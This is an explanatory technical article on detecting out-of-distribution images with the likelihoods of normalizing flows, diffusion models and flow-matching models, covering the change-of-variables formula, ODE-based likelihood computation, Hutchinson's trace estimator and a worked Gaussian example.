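# Out-of-distribution detection with the likelihoods of flow and diffusion models

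## Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that a machine-learning model learned from. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). One old approach uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training data. Many such models can also compute a new input's probability density under the model, and the detector flags inputs whose density is low. Flow models and diffusion models, two closely related kinds of image generator, can provide this density, though computing it takes some work.

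A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object (aeroplanes, cats, trucks and so on) has no output for "none of these". Its ten class probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, so it will assign a photograph of a house number to one of the ten classes, possibly with high confidence. Much smaller changes to the input can also cause errors. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite a case in which rotating a handwritten digit led a network to predict a different digit with high confidence. Some other component has to detect inputs like the house number before anyone relies on the classifier's answer.

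### Bishop's proposal

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) described an obstacle to using neural networks in industry: engineers had trouble showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine operation. He identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important potential source of errors. He then described a quantitative procedure for assessing the novelty of an input and demonstrated it on monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines.

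*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) restates the rule as fitting a density p(x) to the training inputs and choosing a threshold λ > 0, then accepting an input x if p(x) > λ and flagging it otherwise. A common way to choose λ is to decide in advance what share of the training distribution the detector should accept, such as 95%.

The test soon found uses in medicine and engineering. In *Neural Networks*, Jordan and Bishop (1996) describe a breast-cancer screening system that fits p(x) to normal mammograms only. A low value on a new image marks a region as unusual, and an experienced clinician then examines that region. In *Novelty detection in jet engines*, Tarassenko, Nairac and colleagues treated the density of the training data as the best statistical description of normality and aimed to model the vibration spectra of engines during their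 pass-off tests.

The rule is appealing in both cases because it needs no examples of faults or tumours, which are rare and varied, only normal data, which are plentiful. It also needs no class labels, which matters in fields such as histopathology, where labelling takes an expert. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) adds two more advantages. Training a network to predict labels may discard information that would help detect foreign inputs, and a detector trained on particular foreign examples tends to overfit them and then make confident errors on other kinds of foreign data.

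There is also a tidy probabilistic reason for wanting p(x). The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors as

$$p(x,y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x).$$

A classifier models only the first factor, the probability of a label given the input, and leaves out the second, which measures how common such inputs are.

The early evidence was limited by present standards. According to Morningstar and colleagues, Bishop's model learned from four classes of data and detected a fifth. Each input had only 16 numbers, and they suspect that the success was a coincidence or was partly due to this low dimension. By comparison, a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers.

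Density is also only one possible criterion because, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, many different regions hold 95% of a distribution. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, we can remove both tails (beyond ±1.96), only the upper tail (beyond 1.64), or a thin strip around zero. Each cut discards 5% of the samples. Bishop's rule selects the first, because the high-density region has the smallest volume of all regions with a given share of the samples. That preference is sensible if foreign inputs are equally likely to land anywhere in the space, but real ones, such as house numbers, are not.

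### Density, mass and changes of scale

Integrating a probability density over a region gives the region's probability mass, which is how often samples fall there. For a small region, the mass is roughly the density times the volume. Total mass must equal 1, but density at a point has no upper limit, so it is not itself a probability. For example, if X is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.5, its density must be 2 everywhere on that interval for the total mass to equal 1. Papers on detection mostly use "likelihood" to mean the density p(x), usually in the form log p(x), even for inputs unrelated to the training data.

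A region's probability mass depends on its volume as well as its density, so a low-density region can still hold most of the samples. A region with a thousandth of another's density and ten thousand times its volume holds ten times the mass. Such ratios are unusual in two or three dimensions but ordinary in 3,072, where doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^3072.

Density also changes when the scale does. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], with density 1, and let Y = 2X. Then Y is uniform on [0, 2], and its density is 1/2. No sample has become rarer; the same mass now covers twice the length. In general, if y = f(x) for a smooth invertible f, the mass in a small interval around x must equal the mass in the matching interval around y, so

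$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dy}{dx}\right|^{-1}.$$

Density falls where the map spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. With many dimensions the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of f, takes the place of the derivative. Its absolute value is the factor by which f scales small volumes. Generative models mostly use the formula in the direction from data x to a noise vector z = f(x), and in logarithms:

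$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|.$$

The first term is the log-density of the noise vector under a simple known distribution. The second corrects for the local change of volume. Either term can give an input a high likelihood, which is important when the detector fails.

### The model families

A **normalizing flow** is a model built on this formula. The designer fixes the distribution of z, usually a standard Gaussian, and trains an invertible neural network f to maximize the log-likelihood of the training data. To generate a new image, one draws z and applies the inverse of f. It is hard to build a network that is flexible and invertible and has a determinant that is fast to compute. A common solution is the affine coupling layer, which copies one half of the input unchanged, feeds that half into ordinary neural networks, and uses their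 outputs to scale and shift the other half. Because the layer's output contains the copied half, one can recompute the scales and shifts and undo them, however complicated the networks inside are. The log-determinant of the layer is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. When layers are stacked, their log-determinants add up, and the components are reordered between layers so that the network does not keep copying the same half. Glow, the flow by Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) that many detection experiments use, is a deep stack of this kind.

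A **continuous normalizing flow** (CNF) replaces the stack with motion in time. A network defines a velocity field v(x,t), and each point follows the ordinary differential equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x,t)$$

from noise at t = 0 to data at t = 1. Running the equation backwards recovers the noise vector, so the map is invertible without any special layers. The volume correction becomes an integral along the path of the divergence of v, which measures local expansion or contraction.

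A **diffusion model** starts from a process that gradually adds noise to the data. Here t = 1 is data and t = 0 is noise, so the process runs backward in time (many papers use the opposite convention). At each noise level, a network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data with respect to the input. A sampler then uses the score to remove the noise step by step. The standard sampler adds randomness as it goes, so it does not give an invertible map from noise to image. But every such process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability flow ODE, whose solutions have the same distribution at each time. A simple formula gives the ODE's velocity field from the score, so a trained diffusion model can also be used as a continuous normalizing flow.

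**Flow matching** trains the velocity field directly. In its simplest form, each training step draws a noise vector x₀, a training image x₁ and a random time t, and computes the point (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ on the straight line between x₀ and x₁. The network takes this point and the time as input and is trained with squared error to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. The lines for many pairs pass near the same point, so the network learns their average velocity, and this average field carries the noise distribution to the data distribution. Training doesn't require solving a differential equation. Unlike the training of a layered flow, it also doesn't use the likelihood, so the density has to be computed afterwards.

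*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) sorts these families by whether a detector can get a likelihood from them. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a network that tries to tell its images from real ones, give no likelihood. Variational autoencoders, which generate images from a compressed random code, and denoising diffusion probabilistic models, the discrete-step form of diffusion, give only a lower bound on it. Normalizing flows, score-based diffusion models and flow matching give the likelihood itself, either exactly or as an accurate estimate, through the change-of-variables formula. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN, which predict an image one pixel at a time, also give it exactly. The division within diffusion models depends more on the calculation than on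 the network, since a network from the discrete-step form also yields a score, and therefore a probability flow ODE.

A lower bound is less suited to detection than the exact likelihood because the gap between the two can vary across inputs, so the bound may rank them differently than the likelihood would. Even an exact likelihood is computed under the distribution the model has learned, which may differ from the distribution of the data.

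### Measures and datasets

The *entropy* of a distribution p is its average negative log-density, H(p) = −E[log p(X)]. For continuous data it can be negative, since densities can exceed 1. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from p to a model q is the average of log p(X) − log q(X) over samples X from p; it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Together they give

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log q(X)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

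The entropy of the data is constant, so raising the average log-likelihood of the training data is the same as shrinking the divergence. The average covers only training data, so no term in it specifically penalizes high density on house numbers. Only the requirement that total probability equal 1 discourages it.

*Bits per dimension* (bpd) is the negative log-likelihood in base 2, divided by the number of input dimensions, so lower bpd means higher likelihood. For images, pixel values are conventionally measured on their original scale of 0 to 255. These values are whole numbers, and Nalisnick and colleagues follow the usual practice of adding noise to them during training, which brings the density closer to a probability for the discrete image. A model that spreads its density evenly over all possible images scores 8 bpd. Their version of Glow reached 3.46 bpd on test images from its own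 training distribution. Small differences in bpd correspond to enormous differences in density. On a 32 × 32 colour image, a difference of one bpd is a factor of 2 to the power 3,072 in density. Doubling the scale of every coordinate would lower the density by the same factor.

Two further metrics describe the detector, both computed from a detection score that should be higher for OOD inputs. Under Bishop's rule, this score is −log p(x). *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that ID inputs tend to get the higher scores. *FPR95* is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Papers usually treat ID as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID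 inputs. Some papers treat OOD as the positive class, and then FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold flags 95% of OOD inputs.

Most of the experiments draw on a handful of small image collections.

| Dataset | Content | Images | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ten classes of animals and vehicles | 60,000 | 32 × 32, colour |
| SVHN | Digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers | About 99,000, plus a larger extra set | 32 × 32, colour |
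| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | About 200,000 | Colour; experimenters usually shrink them |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 70,000 | 28 × 28, greyscale |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing | 70,000 | 28 × 28, greyscale |

An experimenter trains a model on one collection and tests it on another of the same format, so that the model can process both. The standard pair is CIFAR-10 for training and SVHN for testing, which is the house-number example from the beginning. Nobody would confuse a horse with a street number, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that flows trained on CIFAR-10 give house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs they were trained on. Ding and colleagues found the same with a diffusion model.

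## Computing a log-likelihood with an ODE solver

A layered flow such as Glow computes log p(x) in one pass through the network. For a continuous normalizing flow, a numerical solver carries the image back along the flow to t = 0 and adds up how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the image along the way. For a diffusion model, one first converts the score into a velocity and then does the same calculation.

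### The change-of-variables formula in continuous time

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, started from ordinary deep networks. Many of these add a correction to their input at each layer, and Euler's method, the simplest way of solving a differential equation, does the same at each time step. With more layers and smaller corrections, the network approaches a differential equation, and the change-of-variables formula also has a limit:

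$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_t(x(t)) = -\operatorname{div} v(x(t),t), \qquad \operatorname{div} v = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x_i} = \operatorname{tr} J.$$

Here p_t is the density of the moving points at time t, D is the number of dimensions, and J is the Jacobian of the velocity field. Chen and colleagues call this the instantaneous change-of-variables formula and derive it in two ways.

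The first derivation takes a small step. In a short time h, a point x moves to about x′ = x + h v(x,t). The Jacobian of that map is I + hJ, so the ordinary formula gives

$$\log p_{t+h}(x') = \log p_t(x) - \log\left|\det(I + hJ)\right|.$$

In two dimensions, with a and d on the diagonal of J and b and c off it, the determinant is

$$(1+ha)(1+hd) - h^2bc = 1 + h(a+d) + h^2(ad-bc).$$

The off-diagonal entries appear only in the h² term. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because every product in the determinant except the diagonal one contains at least two off-diagonal entries, each with a factor of h. So det(I + hJ) is 1 + h tr J plus terms of order h², and its logarithm is h tr J plus terms of order h². We get the formula by moving log p_t(x) to the left, dividing by h and letting h go to zero.

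Computing the determinant of a general D × D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations, which is why layered flows restrict their networks to special forms. Computing the trace requires only the D diagonal entries, so the network can have any form as long as the differential equation has exactly one solution through each point. Two paths then never meet, and every image leads back to one noise vector. This holds if v is continuous in time and Lipschitz in x, which means the velocities at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the points. Chen and colleagues note that networks with finite weights and the usual activation functions, such as tanh, meet this condition.

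The second derivation starts from conservation of mass at a fixed place. Take a short interval on a line. Mass enters at the left end at the rate p·v and leaves at the right end at the rate p·v there, so the mass inside changes by the difference. In D dimensions this becomes the continuity equation,

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = -\operatorname{div}(p_t v) = -v\cdot\nabla p_t - p_t \operatorname{div} v.$$

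The density at a moving point changes because p_t itself changes and because the point moves to where the density is different. By the chain rule, the movement contributes v·∇p_t, which cancels the first term on the right. This leaves dp_t/dt = −p_t div v along the path, and dividing by p_t gives the formula again.

Using the continuity equation at fixed locations requires the gradient of the density, and Chen and colleagues point out that the usual grid approximation would need a number of grid points exponential in D. Following a single point cancels the gradient term, so the solver only has to track the point's coordinates and its log-density (D + 1 numbers).

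Integrating from noise to data gives the log-likelihood of an input x with noise vector z:

$$\log p_1(x) = \log p_0(z) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(x(t),t)\,dt.$$

The field v(x) = cx has divergence cD, and when c > 0 it moves points directly away from the origin. The rotation v(x₁, x₂) = (−x₂, x₁) has zero divergence, so it moves points without changing the density along their paths.

### Learning the velocity by regression

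The formula applies to any suitable velocity field, and there are several ways to train one. The original way is to maximize the log-likelihood itself. *FFJORD* (Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues, 2018) did this on images and reached 3.40 bpd on CIFAR-10, close to Glow's 3.35, with less than 2% as many parameters. But this approach is slow and hard to scale up, because each training step has to solve the differential equation and the solver must run its steps in sequence.

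Flow matching avoids the solver during training. Training fits the network to the line between one noise vector and one image at a time. In *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) had to show that fitting these separate lines produces a field whose flow carries the whole noise distribution to the data distribution, which is not obvious.

The proof uses the continuity equation. Let Z be standard Gaussian noise, let X be a draw from the data, and let X_t = (1 − t)Z + tX. For a fixed image X = x₁, X_t is Gaussian with mean t x₁ and standard deviation 1 − t, so it concentrates at x₁ as t approaches 1. Let p_t(x|x₁) be its density and u_t(x|x₁) = (x₁ − x)/(1 − t) its velocity field. This velocity equals x₁ − Z for the noise vector Z whose line to x₁ passes through x at time t.

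Each cloud satisfies its own continuity equation. Averaging these equations over the data distribution, an average written E_X below, gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t(x)}{\partial t} = -\operatorname{div}\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[p_t(x|X)\,u_t(x|X)\big] = -\operatorname{div}\big(p_t(x)\,v(x,t)\big),$$

where

$$v(x,t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_X\big[p_t(x|X)\,u_t(x|X)\big]}{p_t(x)} = \mathbb{E}[X - Z \mid X_t = x].$$

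So the right velocity at x is the average velocity of the lines through x, with each image weighted by how likely it is to have produced that point. Squared-error regression learns this average because the mean is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. Lipman and colleagues prove that the loss on individual pairs differs from the loss against the averaged field only by a constant that does not depend on the network's parameters, so the two losses have the same gradient.

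For example, suppose the data take two values, −1 and 1, with equal probability. At t = 0.5, two lines pass through x = 0: one from −1 to 1 with velocity 2, and one from 1 to −1 with velocity −2. The average velocity is 0, so a point at 0 stays there while its neighbours on both sides move away. The divergence at that point is 2, so the log-density there falls at a rate of 2 per unit of time as the mass separates into two groups.

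The individual lines are straight, but the paths of the averaged field generally curve, and a likelihood calculation has to follow them. Lipman and colleagues let each cloud shrink only to a small width σ_min, which makes the regression target x₁ − (1 − σ_min)x₀. The simpler target x₁ − x₀ is also common. *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control* (2026), for example, uses it as standard background.

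### The probability flow ODE

A diffusion model learns the score, so its velocity field takes a further derivation. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, describe the noising process as a stochastic differential equation. Their clock runs from data to noise; write it as s = 1 − t. The process is

$$dx = f(x,s)\,ds + g(s)\,dw,$$

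where the drift f is a deterministic push, w is Brownian motion (continuous random jitter) and g sets the strength of the noise. The density then follows the Fokker–Planck equation, which extends the continuity equation to random motion:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = -\operatorname{div}(f p) + \tfrac12 g^2\operatorname{div}(\nabla p).$$

The gradient of any positive density satisfies ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this into the last term gives

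$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = -\operatorname{div}\Big(p\,\big[f - \tfrac12 g^2\nabla\log p\big]\Big),$$

and this is a continuity equation with the square bracket as the velocity. Points that follow the bracket without any randomness therefore have the same density at every time as the noisy process. Random jitter spreads mass out of crowded regions because more points leave them than enter, and the score term has the same effect on the density by pushing each point towards lower density. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the connection from the other side: remove the noise from the Fokker–Planck equation and the continuity equation remains, with the instantaneous change-of-variables formula as a special case.

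With noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1, the velocity changes sign:

$$v(x,t) = -f(x,1-t) + \tfrac12\,g(1-t)^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x).$$

This is the probability flow ODE. In the "variance preserving" process, the continuous form of denoising diffusion models, the drift is −½βx and g² = β, where β is a time-dependent schedule. The velocity is then ½β(x + ∇log p_t(x)). If the data are already standard Gaussian, the score is −x, so the velocity is zero everywhere, as expected for a process that leaves that distribution unchanged.

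The two processes produce the same densities but follow different individual paths. The noisy process takes an image to a different noise vector each time, while the ODE always takes it to the same one. According to Song and colleagues, this noise vector depends only on the data distribution and the chosen noising process, provided the network learns the score perfectly. They trained two networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 and found that the networks' noise vectors for 16 images were close in every dimension. Training a field by maximum likelihood does not guarantee that two networks will take an image to the same noise vector, because many different flows can produce the same distribution from the same noise.

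For the straight path X_t = (1 − t)Z + tX, the conversion from score to velocity is short. Given the image, X_t is Gaussian with mean tX and standard deviation 1 − t, so the score of that Gaussian is −Z/(1 − t). Averaging over the images that could have led to x gives the score of p_t:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X_t=x]}{1-t}.$$

The definition of the path also gives x = (1 − t) E[Z|x] + t E[X|x]. Solving this for E[X|x] and subtracting E[Z|x] gives a velocity of (x − E[Z|x])/t, or

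$$v(x,t) = \frac{x + (1-t)\,\nabla\log p_t(x)}{t}.$$

A network trained to predict the noise Z or the score therefore also gives the velocity. Conversely, one can compute the score from a flow-matching model's velocity v as (t v − x)/(1 − t).

The conversion above also follows from the probability flow ODE. *Diffusion Models With Learned Adaptive Noise* (2023) gives the drift and noise strength for any process that scales the data by α and adds noise of standard deviation σ. With α = 1 − s and σ = s, the drift is f = −x/(1 − s) and the squared noise strength is g² = 2s/(1 − s). Substituting these into the formula for v and writing 1 − t for s gives the conversion.

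The conversion from score to velocity divides by zero at t = 0. The score of standard Gaussian noise is −x, so the numerator also vanishes there, and the velocity has the finite limit E[X] − x. Code that uses the conversion has to use this limit at t = 0 or stop just short of it. A network trained to predict the velocity directly doesn't have this problem. A diffusion model with another noise schedule doesn't need to be retrained on the straight path, because one can use the probability flow ODE of its own schedule.

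*Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) distinguishes two models that the same network defines, one through the random sampler and one through the ODE. An ODE solver computes the log-likelihood under the ODE model. The two models would assign the same density to an image if the network matched the score exactly, but a trained network only approximates the score, so the densities can differ.

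A low training loss does not guarantee that the ODE's distribution is close to the data distribution. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that when the learned score is imperfect, no theorem bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the ODE's distribution by the score-matching loss.

These likelihoods can still be very good, as measured in bits per dimension (bpd). Song and colleagues reached 2.99 bpd on CIFAR-10 with a model that wasn't trained for likelihood, which they called a record for images with uniform noise added. The ODE gave 3.28 bpd for a network of the original discrete-step kind. The published bounds for that kind of model were 3.70 and 3.75, depending on the training loss, but those were for images without the added noise.

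### From an image to bits per dimension

With a velocity field in hand, the calculation for one image goes as follows.

1. **Dequantize and scale the image.** Add an independent random number u between 0 and 1 to each pixel value y. Then rescale to the range of the model's training data. For the range from −1 to 1, the input is x = 2(y + u)/256 − 1.
2. **Draw a probe vector ε** with D independent entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
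3. **Set up one joint equation** for the position and a running total a, starting from x(1) = x and a(1) = 0:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x,t), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \varepsilon^{\mathsf T} J(x,t)\,\varepsilon.$$

4. **Solve it backwards** from t = 1 to t = 0. The final position x(0) is the noise vector z, and a(0) is an estimate of minus the divergence integral.
5. **Compute the base log-density**, which for a standard Gaussian is log p₀(z) = −(D/2) log 2π − ½‖z‖².
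6. **Add the two parts**: log p₁(x) = log p₀(z) + a(0).
7. **Convert to bits per dimension** on the original pixel scale. For inputs between −1 and 1,

$$\text{bpd} = -\frac{\log p_1(x)}{D\log 2} + 7.$$

Without the noise in the first step, a continuous model could increase its likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on the 256 permitted values. The noise spreads each value over an interval of length 1, but it also adds some randomness to the result. Song and colleagues dequantize this way before computing likelihoods.

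The 7 in the last step corrects for the change of scale. Mapping an interval of length 256 onto one of length 2 divides every coordinate by 128, which raises the log-density by 7 bits per dimension, so the formula adds 7 to undo this. The constant is 8 for inputs between 0 and 1. As a check, a uniform density over the range from −1 to 1 is ½ per coordinate, or 1 bit, and adding 7 gives the 8 bpd of a model that assigns every image the same probability. A large positive log-density is normal on the model's own scale. For example, if the solver returns log p₁(x) = 8,500 for a CIFAR-10 image, then D log 2 is about 2,129 and the result is −3.99 + 7 = 3.01 bpd.

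The solver updates the position and the running total together, because the divergence depends on the position. Grathwohl et al. and Song et al. both used a Runge–Kutta 4(5) method. At each step, this method computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order answer from the same evaluations of the velocity and uses their difference to estimate the error. If the estimate exceeds a tolerance, the solver retries with a smaller step. Song et al. set both the absolute and the relative tolerance to 10⁻⁵. A looser tolerance makes the calculation faster but adds numerical error.

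Diffusion models need some care at both ends of the path. Near the data, the noise vanishes and the score can grow without limit, so Song and colleagues start slightly away from the data, at t = 1 − 10⁻⁵ in the convention used here. They found that a smaller gap generally gives better likelihoods. At the other end, many diffusion processes only approach pure noise in finite time, so p₀ is a Gaussian approximation to the distribution the process reaches, whereas the straight path of flow matching starts from an exact Gaussian. In the "variance exploding" process, which adds noise without shrinking the image, the Gaussian in step 5 must also have the large variance that the process reaches by the end.

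### Hutchinson's estimator

The running total in step 3 uses εᵀJε instead of the trace of J because the exact trace takes much more computation. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes the gradients of neural networks, gives the product of a vector with the Jacobian for about as much computation as one evaluation of v. Computing εᵀJε takes one such product, while the exact trace takes about D, because each diagonal entry is a separate derivative. For a CIFAR-10 image, D is 3,072, so a solve that evaluates the velocity 100 times would need more than 300,000 products.

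Hutchinson's estimator needs one product per evaluation. It applies to any random vector ε whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. Written out,

$$\varepsilon^{\mathsf T}J\varepsilon = \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j] = \begin{cases}1 & i=j\\ 0 & i\neq j.\end{cases}$$

The off-diagonal terms average to zero, and the diagonal terms add up to the trace on average. Suppose J is a 2×2 matrix with −1 and −2 on its diagonal and 0.5 and 0.3 off it. If the probe's entries are ±1, the estimate is −3 + 0.8 when their signs agree and −3 − 0.8 when they differ. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is the true trace, −3. With ±1 probes, all the error comes from the off-diagonal entries of J, because the square of each probe entry is always 1. Gaussian probes are also common, but with them the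 diagonal entries contribute error too.

Grathwohl and colleagues draw the probe ε once and use it for the whole solve. A fresh probe at every evaluation would make the right-hand side of the equation jump randomly, forcing an adaptive solver to take very small steps. Fixing the probe makes the equation deterministic. It introduces no bias, because the expected value of an integral is the integral of the expected value. The average over repeated solves, each with a new probe, converges to the true divergence integral, apart from solver error.

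The estimate is unbiased for log p₁(x) but not for p₁(x). The exponential function is convex, so random error in the logarithm makes the estimated density too high on average. Detectors mostly use the logarithm, where a single probe adds noise to the detection score but no bias.

Computing the exact trace is practical for low-dimensional data. Grathwohl and colleagues used Hutchinson's estimator during training and the exact trace for their test results, except on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the exact trace was infeasible to compute. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025) replaces Hutchinson's estimator in FFJORD with a refinement called Hutch++. The modified model converged in fewer training steps, and its test likelihoods were also computed with the exact trace.

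### A Gaussian example by hand

Every quantity in the calculation has a closed form when both the data and the noise are Gaussian. Suppose the data distribution is N(0, 0.25), which has standard deviation 0.5, the base distribution is N(0, 1), and the input is x = 0.5.

On the straight path, X_t is a sum of two independent Gaussians, so it has mean 0 and variance

$$s(t)^2 = (1-t)^2 + 0.25\,t^2.$$

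Its score is −x/s². Putting this into the conversion formula and simplifying gives

$$v(x,t) = \frac{1.25\,t - 1}{s(t)^2}\,x = \frac{s'(t)}{s(t)}\,x.$$

Every solution of this equation has the form x(t) = s(t)·z, so a point always stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean. Since s(0) = 1 and s(1) = 0.5, solving backward from the input x(1) = 0.5 gives z = 1. Both values lie one standard deviation from the mean of their respective distributions.

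In one dimension the divergence is the derivative of v with respect to x, which is s′/s. Its integral is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{s'(t)}{s(t)}\,dt = \log s(1) - \log s(0) = \log 0.5 = -0.693.$$

The base log-density at z = 1 is −½ log 2π − ½ = −1.419. Subtracting the integral gives −1.419 + 0.693 = −0.726. Computing the log-density of N(0, 0.25) at 0.5 directly gives the same value, −½ log(2π × 0.25) − ½ = −0.726.

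The values along the path, in the order in which the solver meets them, show how the log-density gets there.

| t | Position x(t) | Divergence | Divergence integral from t to 1 | log p_t(x(t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 | −0.726 |
| 0.8 | 0.447 | 0 | 0.112 | −0.614 |
| 0.5 | 0.559 | −1.200 | −0.112 | −0.837 |
| 0.25 | 0.760 | −1.189 | −0.419 | −1.145 |
| 0 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.693 | −1.419 |

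The path from noise to data is curved, even though every training path is a straight line. The point moves inwards from 1 to 0.447 at t = 0.8, then back out to 0.5. Halfway along, the mixture of noise and image is narrower than the average of their two widths, because their independent deviations partly cancel. This narrowing also makes the divergence change sign at t = 0.8, so the log-density of the point rises above its final value before falling back.

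The velocity in this example is proportional to x, so the divergence is the same at every position and the volume correction is 0.693 for every input. Typical and extreme inputs therefore differ only in the base term. At x = 2, the noise vector is 4, the base log-density is −8.919, and the log-likelihood is −8.226. The velocity field of an image model is not linear, so the divergence integral varies between images and can change how they rank.

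This example is also a good first test for a program, because the sign of the integral is easy to get wrong when the solver runs backwards. In the paper by Grathwohl and colleagues, the joint equation for position and log-density has the opposite sign from the integrated formula just before it, and the integrated formula is correct. For x = 0.5, a program with the wrong sign returns −2.112 instead of −0.726.

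## Checking the numerical accuracy of the likelihood

A program that computes the likelihood of an image under a continuous flow returns an estimate, even though the formula is exact and papers often call the likelihood exact. The program usually replaces the trace with a random estimate and the continuous path with a finite number of steps. It also adds noise to the pixels, and for a diffusion model it stops slightly short of the data. One can measure each effect by changing one setting and rerunning the calculation with the random seeds fixed, so that a test of a new tolerance uses the same probe vector and pixel noise as before.

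### The variance of the trace estimate

Hutchinson's estimator εᵀJε depends only on the symmetric part of the Jacobian, S = ½(J + Jᵀ), because the rest cancels. With one probe, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\pm1} = 2\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{Gauss}} = 2\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}^2.$$

*Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) gives the first formula, for probes with entries ±1 (Rademacher probes). *Hutch++* (2020) gives the second, for Gaussian probes.

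Take the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose trace is 2. A Rademacher probe returns 2 + ε₁ε₂, which is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so the variance is 1. A Gaussian probe returns ε₁² + ε₂² + ε₁ε₂. Each square contributes a variance of 2 and the product contributes 1, for a total of 5. We would need five times as many Gaussian probes for the same accuracy.

The difference can be much larger for images. If the Gaussian example from the last section is extended to 3,072 dimensions, with each coordinate drawn independently from N(0, 0.25), the Jacobian is a multiple of the identity matrix at every time, so a Rademacher probe gives the divergence integral with no error. The estimate from a single Gaussian probe has a standard deviation of 0.693 × √(2 × 3,072), or about 54 nats (units of natural logarithm). In this many dimensions 0.01 bpd is 21.3 nats, so the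 standard deviation is about 0.026 bpd. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) advises against Gaussian probes when the trace estimate stands on its own. They are still in use, though. *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025), for example, computes test likelihoods with them.

The solver keeps one probe for the whole path, so the errors at successive times don't average out as independent errors would. The variance formulas therefore apply to the Jacobian integrated over the path. Reducing the error requires repeating the solve with new probes or carrying several running totals in one solve, each with its own probe. Averaging over n probes reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √n.

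*StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026) compares each estimate of the trace with the exact value for a diffusion model of 26 measurement uncertainties in the brightness of galaxies. The dimension is low enough to compute the trace exactly.

| Trace method | Standard deviation of the log-likelihood error (nats) | Speed relative to the exact trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 probe | 6.12 | 2.3 |
| 2 probes | 4.37 | 1.9 |
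| 4 probes | 3.08 | 1.4 |
| 8 probes | 2.14 | 0.9 |
| Exact trace | 0 | 1 |

Estimating the trace with eight probes took longer than computing it exactly and still gave an error of about 2 nats. The more elaborate Hutch++ estimator did no better. With four probes, its error was 2.98 nats and it ran at a tenth of the speed of the exact computation. With a few dozen dimensions, there is little reason to estimate the trace instead of computing it exactly.

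Papers differ in whether they estimate the trace or compute it exactly. *Hadronic Mono-Z Dark Matter Sensitivity with Flow Matching on CMS Open Data* (Rasineni and Bhavishya, 2026) estimates it with a single Rademacher probe to get the density of particle collisions with 32 features each. Judging by the table, the exact trace would probably have taken two or three times as much computation. *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Guillen-Perez, 2026) compresses driving trajectories from 160 numbers to 12 and computes the exact trace in the compressed space.

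On CIFAR-10, Jagwani and colleagues needed about 980 velocity evaluations per solve, so computing the exact trace would have taken about three million Jacobian products per image. That might be feasible as a spot check on a few images, but not for a whole test set. They instead estimated the trace with one or two probes, and the mean over 2,048 images was 3.403 bpd with one and 3.402 with two. We can infer little about any single image from this agreement, because a random error of 0.03 bpd, or 64 nats, in each image would typically move the mean by less than 0.001.

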